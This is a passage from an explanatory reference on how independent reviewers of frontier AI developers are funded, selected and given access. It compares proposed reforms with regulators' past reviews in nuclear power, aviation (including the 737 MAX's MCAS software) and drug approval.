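A reviewer can depend on a developer for money, selection, access and future work. An evaluator that refuses a company's money may still need its permission to examine a model, and a consultant whose fee is guaranteed this year may still want to be hired again next year.

Selection can distort a review even when every reviewer is honest. In the ransomware example from the start of this reference, the developer would hold back its model if the expected yearly harm exceeded $50 million. Suppose three honest reviewers would estimate the harm at $30 million, $60 million and $90 million. A developer that knows their reputations can hire the first one and release the model. If someone else picked one of the three at random, the estimate would have a two-in-three chance of exceeding the limit. Developers can also choose when to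 be reviewed, and Charnock and colleagues warn that those who arrange reviews case by case may be more willing to do so when they expect good results.

Developers also decide who may examine their models and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes, and researchers who probe the models risk losing access or facing legal threats. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators who need future access can be under pressure even if they charge a fixed fee or nothing. Several of the paper's authors work for METR or Apollo Research, so they have presumably experienced this pressure themselves.

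### Who pays for the tests in system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 paper, traced the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them and to their funders. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations themselves. The same few outside organisations appeared in several developers' cards, and some received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources supplied most of the visible funding, which was significantly more concentrated than would be expected by chance.

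The count gives a short quiz the same weight as months of red-teaming, and it covers only the funding that organisations disclose. A high share of internal testing is not a problem in itself, since developers should test their own models. The concentration of funders is more worrying for threat models. If a few donors pay for most outside work and share the same priorities, a risk pathway that none of them considers important may go unexamined at every company.

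Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised nonprofits and government institutes together had only a few hundred people working full time on the safety of the most advanced AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

### METR, Accenture and government testers

| Reviewer | Money | Selection and access | Future work |
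|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations; no payment from developers, but free model access and computing | The developer has to agree | The next review depends on the developer's goodwill |
| Accenture | Anthropic pays | Anthropic chose the firm and gives it access | Further evaluation work, and a separate business built on Anthropic's products |
| Government institutes | Taxpayers | The institute sets its priorities, but the developer has to agree | No fees to lose, but the institute needs access to the next model and answers to politicians |

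METR has little direct financial reason to please a developer, but the free computing can be substantial. The investigators used $400,000 worth to investigate the Hugging Face attack. If they had needed to buy it themselves, they might have read far fewer transcripts, so refusing such help could also make a review less thorough.

Goodwill matters more than payment. In the report on its four-company pilot, METR wrote that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies". It acknowledged that this had affected the design of the process and some smaller judgments, but said it stood by its "claims and conclusions even in light of these considerations".

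The admission and the defence are compatible, because METR mostly described softening or omitting details rather than changing its estimate of the risk. METR also volunteered the information, which an evaluator trying to hide its dependence would be unlikely to do. Its need for goodwill did not stop it from publishing a severe review of Anthropic's misalignment argument in October. But nobody can compare METR's reports with those it would have written with a legal right to return to each company.

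Accenture has a much closer commercial relationship with the company it evaluates. Its AI business, Faculty, will lead the work inside Anthropic, including red-teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. Faculty had already helped Anthropic build tests in computational biology. When Anthropic announced the deal, it wrote that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Spread evenly, that minimum would be $200 million a year from each company, roughly twice the British institute's budget.

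Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Anthropic thinks the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, but says neither source exists yet. Direct payment is reasonable as a temporary measure, though the company has less reason to hurry towards a replacement once a five-year arrangement is in place.

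Accenture is fairly independent by one common test. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence when it supplies more than 10% or 15% of their fees. Even if Accenture received all of Anthropic's $200 million a year, that would be well under 1% of its revenue of roughly $70 billion. A small evaluator with the same contract would get almost all of its revenue from Anthropic.

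The test does not cover Accenture's other ties to Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to sell Claude to large organisations, and Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on it. Stanciuc adds that Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. A damaging finding about Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales, even if its evaluation fee were safe. Managing the evaluators separately would help, but they would still work for a firm with a financial interest in the result.

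Government testers have no fee or consulting business to protect, but political priorities can influence their work. Donors can similarly influence a nonprofit's work by choosing which questions to fund.

### Evaluators from the same circle

Critics also object to the evaluators' social and intellectual ties. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading AI companies. Some evaluators, including people at METR, have also drawn criticism for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that focuses on how to do the most good and whose members have long worked on catastrophic risks from AI.

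Curi gives two examples of personal ties. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. The other example is an Anthropic employee who had recently moved to METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from the leading developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation finished. AI companies and safety officials also say that the research community has always been small and that people who have worked at a developer are well qualified to evaluate its models.

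The two problems that critics describe would produce opposite errors. Friendship with developers might make an evaluator too lenient, while a long-standing belief that AI could cause a catastrophe might make one too alarmed. These errors need not cancel out, because a group could trust a company's staff too much and also worry too much about its technology. People with similar training may also overlook the same pathway to harm. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) complain in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that plans for outside review concentrate on catastrophic risks from the models themselves and neglect the harms that arise when a particular organisation uses a model.

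The size of the field explains why the ties exist, but it doesn't make them harmless. Banning everyone with a connection would probably remove many of the people best able to find a mistake. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which lead auditors would hold no shares in the company, other team members would disclose theirs, and a recent employee could do a narrow technical task under someone else's direction. Charnock and colleagues would rotate evaluators between reviews, or have evaluators outside the company check the findings of those who work inside it. Rotation reduces the risk that evaluators become too familiar with the company, but each new team has to learn the company's systems.

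Some common rules are beginning to appear. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions cover access to models, pay that depends on results, and when an evaluator should step aside because of a conflict of interest. None of these rules would provide a reviewer who thinks differently. To get one, a developer would need a second team from another industry, such as a bank's fraud investigators or a defence contractor's hackers.

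### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence that auditors' reports depend on who chooses and pays them comes from pollution control in India. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year field experiment with the environmental regulator in the state of Gujarat. The state required many factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

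The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. The 240 in the control group went on hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed the system:

- They assigned the auditors at random.
- They paid them a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

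Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' figures clustered suspiciously just below the limit. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Even auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new rules, so replacing dishonest people with honest ones does not fully explain the improvement.

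Average emissions from factories in the second group also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk from the regulator's penalties.

Given these results, it is hard to argue that professional honesty is enough to keep a reviewer impartial when the company chooses and pays that reviewer. The results also show that better auditing can change companies' behavior as well as auditors' reports. But the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed. A developer that paid into a central fund but still chose its own reviewer would be adopting only part of what the experiment tested.

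Repeat checks are also much easier for pollution than for AI risk. An engineer can return to the same chimney and measure the same gas. A second AI tester could likewise repeat the filter test in the ransomware example, but nobody can yet check a forecast of how many criminals will try the attack next year. A bonus for accuracy would therefore make sense for the filter test but not for the forecast, since the people awarding it wouldn't know the right answer.

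Gujarat also had many auditors, a legal duty to admit them and a numerical limit for each pollutant, whereas AI has few qualified evaluators, mostly voluntary access and little agreement about acceptable risk. There is no evidence that AI evaluators invent results the way the Gujarat auditors did. They are more likely to show bias by leaving a question unasked or conceding a doubtful point. The same reform might therefore bring a smaller improvement in AI, and researchers would find that improvement harder to detect.

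### Four levels of assurance

Readers of a review also need to know how easily the company could have misled the reviewer. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this, with stricter rules on independence at the higher levels. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | What the auditor does | Who audits, and on what terms | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
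| AAL-1, limited | Tests one system for a few weeks and takes most company statements on trust | One organisation or small team; ordinary disclosure of conflicts | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Spends months on models and company practices, repeats some internal tests and interviews staff | Accredited evaluators with cooling-off periods, several sources of revenue and published terms | $1 million or more |
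| AAL-3, high | Stays for years and may examine any system or decision | Several auditors; someone other than the company pays | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Looks continuously for deliberate deception, including hidden training and tampered hardware | Independently selected teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor could find a dangerous ability that shows up in ordinary tests, but would probably miss a hidden training run. An AAL-2 auditor could catch a developer reporting only its favourable results, but would still assume that the developer was not actively deceiving it. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all developers near the frontier and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

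METR's November assessment of Anthropic matched AAL-2 in its length and its staff interviews, but it covered one question rather than the company's practices as a whole. Accenture's work could not reach AAL-3 while Anthropic pays for it, no matter how much the evaluators see.

The levels usefully separate confidence in an audit from the safety of the company, so an AAL-3 auditor might be very confident that a developer's safeguards are terrible. A high level also doesn't guarantee that the auditor has asked the right question. Brundage and colleagues found that outsiders had done little to assess whether safeguards were sufficient for a clearly defined threat model.

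### A pooled fund and an outside selector

Kalkar and colleagues propose a law requiring developers to pay into a common fund. A separate administrator, with no developer or evaluator involved in running it, would choose and pay the evaluators. Evaluators would bid by submitting plans for the work, and a committee would compare prices only among bids that met the requirements for expertise and security. If several evaluators qualified, they could take turns. A developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but could not choose a replacement.

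The fund would pay evaluators at agreed stages of the work, whatever they found, so they would not earn more for a favourable result or for reporting more failures. It would also keep a protected reserve for repeat tests and incidents, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could block its use. The reserve could pay for repeat checks like those in Gujarat.

Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they have an interest in a fund that would pay evaluators. The paper's examples from finance support only parts of the plan. American law makes listed companies pay for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors' work, but those companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Britain's financial regulator can order a firm to pay for an outside expert's review and can appoint the expert, which is closer to the proposal.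 A government could use the same method on a single developer it was worried about, without first setting up an industry-wide fund.

AI companies could quickly create a voluntary trust to pay reviewers, but it would be weaker because any company could later stop contributing. Meta put $130 million into a similar trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what people may post on Meta's platforms. The trust, rather than Meta, holds the contracts with board members, but the board still relies on Meta to top up the money.

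The cost should not be a serious obstacle for the largest developers. If five companies each paid $5 million a year for work at AAL-3, the fund would need $25 million a year, an eighth of what Anthropic alone expects to invest annually alongside Accenture. Finding enough qualified people would be much harder. With only a handful of evaluators for a subject such as virology, excluding those with conflicts of interest might leave nobody to assign.

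A pooled fund would stop developers from paying reviewers directly, and having an outside body choose the reviewer would stop them from picking a lenient one. Neither would help if the developer could still refuse access or offer the reviewer a job afterwards, so the fund needs to be paired with a legal right of access and a cooling-off period before reviewers can work for the developer. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular payment model because there is so little evidence about which works best. They suggest that insurers could pay for reviews, since an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. That would work better for harms a policy covers than for a catastrophe too large for any insurer to pay for.

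### Accreditation and a duty to respond

Several US states have begun to regulate the reviewers. Kalkar and colleagues describe a California law of September 2026, SB 813, under which evaluators can earn official recognition by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. The law does not require developers to use them. Connecticut has created a pilot programme for up to five such organisations. Illinois went further and requires large developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028. These audits check compliance with the law, but developers hire the auditors themselves, so an Illinois auditor could face much the same pressure to please the client as a Gujarat auditor did before the experiment.

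Accreditation can keep out unqualified firms, and the accrediting body can withdraw it from an evaluator that does poor work. Kalkar and colleagues would limit each accreditation to particular subjects, so that an expert on classroom software could not automatically assess hacking risks. The accrediting body would inspect the most consequential reviews, those that drew credible complaints, and a random sample of the rest. But official recognition is weak protection if companies can still shop around. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid government-designated agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another.

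Even an independent and competent reviewer may have no effect on the developer. The worst polluters in Gujarat cut their pollution because a regulator could penalize them, while an AI developer can often accept a report and do nothing. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers reply publicly to reviewers, and a duty to respond would make those replies compulsory. A company could still give a bad answer, but other experts could examine it, and a regulator would have something specific to question.

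Brundage and colleagues propose putting a company's objections in the audit record next to the auditor's replies. If a company withheld evidence without a good reason, the auditor would count the refusal against the company, as financial auditors can. For example, a developer that would not let anyone test its monitor could not claim in its threat model that the monitor stops attacks. Developers could agree to this rule, and to a deadline for answering each finding, in the contracts they already sign with evaluators.

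## How regulators reviewed industry hazard analyses in nuclear power, aviation and drugs

A company needs a regulator's permission to run a reactor, sell an airliner or market a drug, so it cannot ignore the regulator's review. Nuclear and aircraft companies submit a hazard analysis, the engineering equivalent of a threat model, which sets out what could go wrong, how likely that is and what would prevent it. Drug companies submit evidence from trials. American regulators have reviewed these submissions for decades, with powers that most AI evaluators lack, and have still made serious mistakes.

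### How a reactor gets its licence

An American reactor company gives the regulator a safety analysis that lists plausible accidents, such as a burst cooling pipe or a loss of outside power, and explains how the plant is designed to handle each. Government engineers send the company written questions, and the company answers them or changes the design. A standing group of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, gives a separate opinion.

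The committee dates from 1947, and Congress later gave it a basis in law. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, describes one of its first disputes, over the reactors at Hanford that made plutonium for nuclear weapons. The committee wanted to keep people away from each reactor by a distance that depended on its power:

distance in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts)

For a reactor of 250,000 kilowatts, that meant five miles. Some of the resulting circles extended beyond the site, so the committee instead asked General Electric, which ran Hanford, for foolproof safety devices. General Electric never found any, and the government still needed the plutonium.

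For many years reactor safety analyses did not include calculated probabilities. Engineers used their judgment to decide which accidents were credible, and designers could ignore the rest. In 1953 General Electric tried to calculate the chance of a reactor disaster, but within eight months it concluded that it could not get realistic figures. Its staff struggled to imagine every way a reactor could fail, and its statisticians and engineers did not understand each other's fields.

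### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, began a study of the overall risk from reactors. Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, led more than 50 contractors and government staff. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 because its two duties conflicted, and a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published the final report in October 1975. The outsiders who later criticised the study were therefore checking the government's own analysis rather than a company's.

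Rasmussen's team used a method now called probabilistic risk assessment. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a leak, and branches at each safety system depending on whether it works. A fault tree works backward from a system's failure to the broken valves or human mistakes that could cause it. By combining failure rates for the parts, the team could estimate the chance of an accident that had never happened.

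The method can badly underestimate risk if failures have a common cause. Suppose each of two backup pumps fails once in every 100 attempts to start it. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail together once in 10,000 attempts. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from botched maintenance that disables both, they will fail together slightly more than once in 1,000 attempts, over ten times as often.

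The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) announced that a person living near a nuclear plant had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident. It called the study behind this estimate "a soundly based and impressive work". Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee responsible for nuclear policy, thought the study gave a misleading impression of certainty and asked for an independent group to write a new summary. The NRC instead appointed seven experts with differing views on nuclear safety, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the whole study.

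Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the chance of a meltdown estimated in the study they reviewed was too high or too low. They were certain that the estimate's margins of error were too narrow, but could not say by how much. The study lacked data on many failures, handled common causes inadequately and sometimes used the wrong statistics. But it also did not account for operators' ability to improvise in an emergency, which would make the estimate too high.

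The group also doubted the study's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk. There was good reason to doubt the conclusion about fires, since one at the Browns Ferry plant in March 1975 had burned for seven hours and affected more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety.

Lewis and colleagues called the study "inscrutable" because readers could hardly follow a calculation from start to finish. *Review of the Reactor Safety Study* (1974), by the AEC's regulatory staff, had already suggested explaining the methods and results better. Rasmussen's team had also ignored or evaded some sound criticisms of its draft. Lewis and colleagues especially criticized the summary, the part that most politicians and members of the public read, because it understated the uncertainty and the full consequences of an accident.

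Even so, the group considered the basic method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience alone could establish. The power industry's research institute, EPRI, defended the study against the group's criticism. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's figures were probably quite pessimistic and could be too optimistic by less than a factor of four.

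### What the regulator withdrew

On January 18, 1979, the NRC (1979) accepted the group's findings. It withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the numerical estimate of overall risk as reliable. It kept the parts of the study that had enough data behind them. Staff could still use the figures to compare two designs or rank possible accidents if they considered the criticisms, but not as the main basis for a decision.

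The NRC also told staff to send the Lewis report to everyone known to have received the original study, and to find out which licences and other decisions had relied on the study's figures. An AI developer could do the same after correcting a risk report. For example, when Anthropic raised its earlier rating for known weapons because of the gap in its filter, it could have listed every release decision that had depended on the old rating.

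Ten weeks later, on March 28, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The normal cooling pumps stopped, and the backup pumps failed because of an unauthorised maintenance procedure. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. Because the control panel was misleading, the operators believed the valve had closed, and they shut down pumps that the reactor needed.

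The accident supported two findings of the discredited study, that small leaks were more dangerous than most engineers thought and that a reactor building would probably contain the effects of severe damage. But Rasmussen's team had not identified the sequence in which operators misread an instrument and turned off the pumps, and it had studied a reactor of a different design.

Six months before the accident, the Lewis group warned that the NRC's research and rules did not adequately reflect the study's findings on small leaks and human error. The NRC had overpromoted the study's least reliable number and neglected some of its best advice, though nobody can know whether a faster response would have prevented the accident.

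The NRC kept developing the method and formally endorsed wider use of it in 1995. Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis group, later said that the study had captured all the important accident sequences. His praise appears in Bartel's history, which the NRC published, and he had joined the agency as a senior research official shortly before the group reported. The praise also seems generous for a study of just two reactors, both running at full power. It is easier to defend the more modest conclusion that a risk model can rank dangers usefully even when its estimate of total risk is unreliable. Murray and colleagues took a similar view of their cyberattack models, advising against basing decisions on the exact figures.

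### How aircraft makers classify failures

An aircraft maker lists each function of a new aircraft and works out what would happen if the function stopped or started at the wrong moment. It puts each failure in a category according to the harm it could do, and the category determines how rare the failure must be. The maker then argues in a system safety assessment that the design meets these limits. The usual limits are roughly as follows:

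| Category | Possible effect | Highest acceptable frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Much more work or a smaller safety margin | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion flight hours |

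Unlike most capability thresholds in AI, these categories combine the size of the harm with its probability. But applying them depends on which category the manufacturer chooses for a failure and how it assumes the pilots will respond.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of a manufacturer's employees approve parts of this work on the government's behalf. Most aviation regulators delegate this way because companies have experts that governments lack. The regulator must still supervise those employees and know enough about the aircraft to decide which questions to keep for itself.

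### The flight-control software on the 737 MAX

Boeing designed the 737 MAX as a more efficient version of the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), the size and position of the MAX's new engines led Boeing to add software called MCAS so that the aircraft would handle like earlier 737s. MCAS could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

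Two of the aircraft crashed shortly after take-off, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people, DW reported, and investigators suspected that a single faulty sensor had triggered MCAS each time. After the first crash, the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual but let the aircraft keep flying, still relying on pilots to recognise and correct the fault. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash.

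The FAA asked experts from NASA, nine foreign or international aviation authorities and its own staff to examine how it had certified the Boeing 737 MAX's flight controls. None of the FAA staff on the team, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), had worked on the original approval. The team reported its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

Boeing first designed MCAS for the MAX to act in unusual high-speed turns. During flight tests, the company extended the software to low speeds, where it behaved much more aggressively. Boeing considered the high-speed case the critical one and did not update its safety assessment. The assessment covered the software only up to Revision C. Revision D added the low-speed settings, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing's engineers also saw little new in MCAS, partly because a military tanker already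 used a version of it.

The rules made this kind of mistake easier. Because the MAX was a variant of an existing aircraft, Boeing had to reassess only the parts it had changed and the areas those changes affected. The review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule, but that the rule did not require anyone to examine how all the changes worked together. The EU's Code of Practice for AI creates a similar risk, since it lets a provider skip outside testing if a model is as safe as one already assessed. That exemption is reasonable only if someone identifies which differences between the two models matter.

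### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing relied on pilots to deal with a false activation of MCAS. Drawing on FAA guidance for test flights, it allowed one second for a pilot to notice the fault and three seconds to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so the expected movement was:

0.27 degrees per second × 4 seconds = 1.08 degrees

Boeing expected pilots to overcome a movement of that size easily, but the review found no study that supported the four-second figure. NASA had found that airline pilots took substantially longer to respond to abnormal events, even ones they expected. A test pilot knows which fault is coming, but the crew of an ordinary flight may face several alarms at once without knowing the cause.

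Boeing also concluded that repeated false activations of the MCAS software were no worse than one, because the crew would rebalance the aircraft after each. If they didn't, each activation would add to the effect of the last. Nobody designed a test of how pilots would cope with MCAS, and Boeing didn't assess their full workload when a faulty sensor triggered warnings as well as the software.

Boeing's calculation for an MCAS failure in the hazardous category was also weak. Boeing multiplied the chance of the failure by a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its flight range. By that calculation, the software could fail as often as once in 10,000 hours and still meet the limit of once in 10 million hours. The review called this a non-standard use of guidance that the FAA had written for choosing flight tests. An AI developer could make the same kind of error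 by multiplying its filter's failure rate by a guess about how rarely anyone would attack it.

### What the FAA did not know

Some FAA staff knew about MCAS, but Boeing had spread the details across many documents and given them to separate groups. The FAA received a summary of the hazard assessment too late to influence the design, and the important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal papers. Boeing also did not submit its analysis of how several failures might combine, although European regulators had recommended doing so.

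Boeing removed the description of MCAS from the draft pilot manual, so the FAA group that judged pilots' training needs did not fully understand the software. In a 2021 agreement with American prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived that group about MCAS.

The FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, while about 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated organisation. The FAA at first kept the job of reviewing the MCAS safety documents, then delegated it to Boeing. A later review found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did this work. They had a stronger conflict of interest than the auditors hired by factories in Gujarat, because they were checking their own employer.

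The review concluded that greater FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. Nobody can prove this, but it is plausible because the FAA's technical staff would probably have demanded a separate analysis if they had understood that the software used the stabiliser in a new way.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move an aircraft without a command from the pilot. It also gives the FAA more control over which company employees may act on its behalf and penalises managers who interfere with them. These changes address the missing information and the pressure on staff, but Congress still let the FAA delegate work to company employees, since the agency would have needed far more engineers to do without them.

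### How the FDA checks a drug trial

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) starts with better evidence than the FAA had on MCAS. A company seeking to sell a new drug submits data on individual patients as well as its conclusions, so the agency's doctors and statisticians can repeat the analysis. They can check, for example, whether a benefit disappears when they include patients who left the trial early. For a difficult decision, the FDA can convene an advisory committee of outside experts and representatives of patients and industry. The committee usually votes after a public meeting.

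The FDA doesn't have to follow the vote. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, compared 298 votes with the agency's later actions and found a match in 262 cases, or 88%. They also cite three earlier counts:

| Period | Decisions covered | Share that went against the committee |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–2006 | New drugs | 28% |
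| 2008–2015 | New products, further uses and safety measures | 22% |
| 2010–2021 | New drugs, further uses, safety measures and withdrawals | 12% |
| 2017–2022 | 133 approval decisions | 14% |

The studies used different methods, so the falling share does not prove that the FDA became more willing to follow its committees. Their results also seem to conflict on which side is more cautious. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, which covered 2008 to 2015, found that the FDA tended to be stricter than its committees when the two disagreed. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that the FDA was stricter in 75% of the disagreements. Daval and colleagues found that the FDA eventually approved 20 of 60 new drugs that committees had voted against, but failed to approve only 5 of 147 that committees had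 supported.

Much of this difference comes from how long after the vote the researchers checked for approval. After one year, the FDA had approved only 8 of the 66 drugs with a negative vote. Many later approvals may have followed new evidence, so they did not necessarily overrule the committee. However, the FDA asked the committee to vote again in only eight cases. In all eight, the second vote was favourable and the FDA approved the drug.

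High agreement between the committee and the FDA is also weak evidence that the committee influenced it. The committee may have persuaded officials, or it may have agreed with a decision they had already made. The FDA chooses when to call a meeting and how to word the question, which gives it some control over the answer.

### The approval of aducanumab

The best-known recent disagreement was over aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen stopped two large trials in 2019 because early results suggested they would fail. A later analysis found a benefit at the high dose in one trial but not in the other. The FDA's clinical reviewers found the favourable trial persuasive, but its statistical reviewer did not. In November 2020 the FDA's advisory committee voted almost unanimously that the evidence was insufficient to show the drug worked.

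The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021 because it removed amyloid plaques, which are deposits in the brain. The agency considered their removal reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients, but it had not asked the committee to vote on that argument. Three committee members resigned, and Biogen discontinued the drug in 2024.

Access to the full data could not settle this dispute because the experts disagreed about what the data meant. But the committee met in public, so outsiders could see the objections and compare them with the FDA's reasons. Readers of METR's November assessment of Anthropic, by contrast, could not examine most of the evidence that the evaluators and the company had found hard to interpret.

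The FDA has since used its committees much less. According to research that Daval and colleagues cite, over half of new drugs went before a committee in 2010, compared with 6% in 2021. STAT's *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* counts 14 committee meetings in 2025, down from 38 in 2024. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* quotes George Tidmarsh, then the agency's drug chief, on votes about individual drugs: "I don't think they're needed". BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports that he also argued the meetings repeated other reviews and took a tremendous amount of work.

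FDA advisory committee meetings resumed in 2026 after a nine-month gap, though BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’* suggests a limited return. RAPS reports that Daval and his co-author Aaron Kesselheim argue that the law requires the FDA to hold such meetings regularly. Even a legal basis for outside review may not stop an agency from avoiding it when it is inconvenient.

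### Five points of comparison

The table compares the three American systems with the arrangements for advanced AI in late 2026.

| | Nuclear power | Aviation | Drugs | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to raw data | Safety analysis and answers to questions | Broad in principle; mainly summaries for MCAS | Data on individual patients | Mostly by agreement; the EU can demand information and access |
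| Power to refuse | Licence to build and run a plant | Certificate before service; power to ground aircraft | Approval before sale | Before launch for public chatbots in China; after release in the EU; no general power in the US |
| In-house expertise | Technical staff and a research office | 24 engineers in the office overseeing Boeing | Doctors and statisticians, with many vacancies | 36 staff in the EU's evaluation unit; over 100 technical staff at Britain's institute |
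| Duty to report changes | Approval for important changes | Approval for design changes | Approval for new uses and major changes | Updated reports under the EU's Code; a new report for each new model in California |
| Learning from accidents | Official inquiries, research and new rules | Independent crash investigators | Required reports of serious side effects | Some incident reporting; inquiries mostly by agreement |

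The FDA's access to data is the most useful precedent for AI, because its reviewers can test a company's conclusions without relying on the evidence the company chooses. The equivalent for an AI developer would be complete test transcripts and records of how its monitors performed. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack first worked from transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and they learned much more when they received a larger set.

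The power to refuse approval is of little use when officials don't know what they are approving. The FAA could have withheld the 737 MAX's certificate, but it had no reason to ask for a safer version of the MCAS software if it thought MCAS was a minor addition. A law that lets an AI regulator block releases would have the same weakness unless developers also had to tell the regulator about important changes made late in training or testing.

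Even a well-established agency can lose its expertise. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, after losing many of its staff the year before. AI regulators would have more trouble coping with such losses because they have fewer staff and compete with very rich companies to hire them.

All three industries learned from their failures, though sometimes slowly. The NRC did not issue a rule on total loss of power at a plant until 1988, 13 years after Rasmussen's team identified the danger. Aviation has the clearest arrangement for learning, because crash investigators work for neither the manufacturer nor the agency that certified the aircraft. By contrast, OpenAI could exclude the failure of its safeguards from the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack.

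### What AI researchers take from other industries

Brundage and colleagues argue that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than food supply chains, consumer products or company accounts. They want auditors to examine a whole AI company, because an evaluator who tests one model or component may wrongly assume that the result applies to everything around it. The history of MCAS supports their argument, since several groups saw pieces of the system but none assessed how the software, the sensor and a surprised crew would interact.

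The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It recommends formal arrangements for access, for companies' responses and repairs, and for checking that the repairs worked. The NRC's 1979 orders to its staff are a good example of such follow-up because they named the tasks and set a deadline for new procedures.

The FDA's 88% agreement is not directly comparable to the 14% of significant findings to which, according to the Belfer Center study, an AI company responded adequately. Daval and colleagues counted any decision that matched the vote, whatever the reason for it, while the Belfer Center study required public credit for the finding.

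### Where AI differs

AI developers release products much faster than companies in these industries. Boeing applied for certification of the 737 MAX in June 2012 and received it in March 2017, while METR's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 lasted ten business days. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because the company may change the model or the software around it. They propose that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions change. Auditors would periodically review matters that change slowly, such as management, return after a major release or incident, and use automated checks in between.

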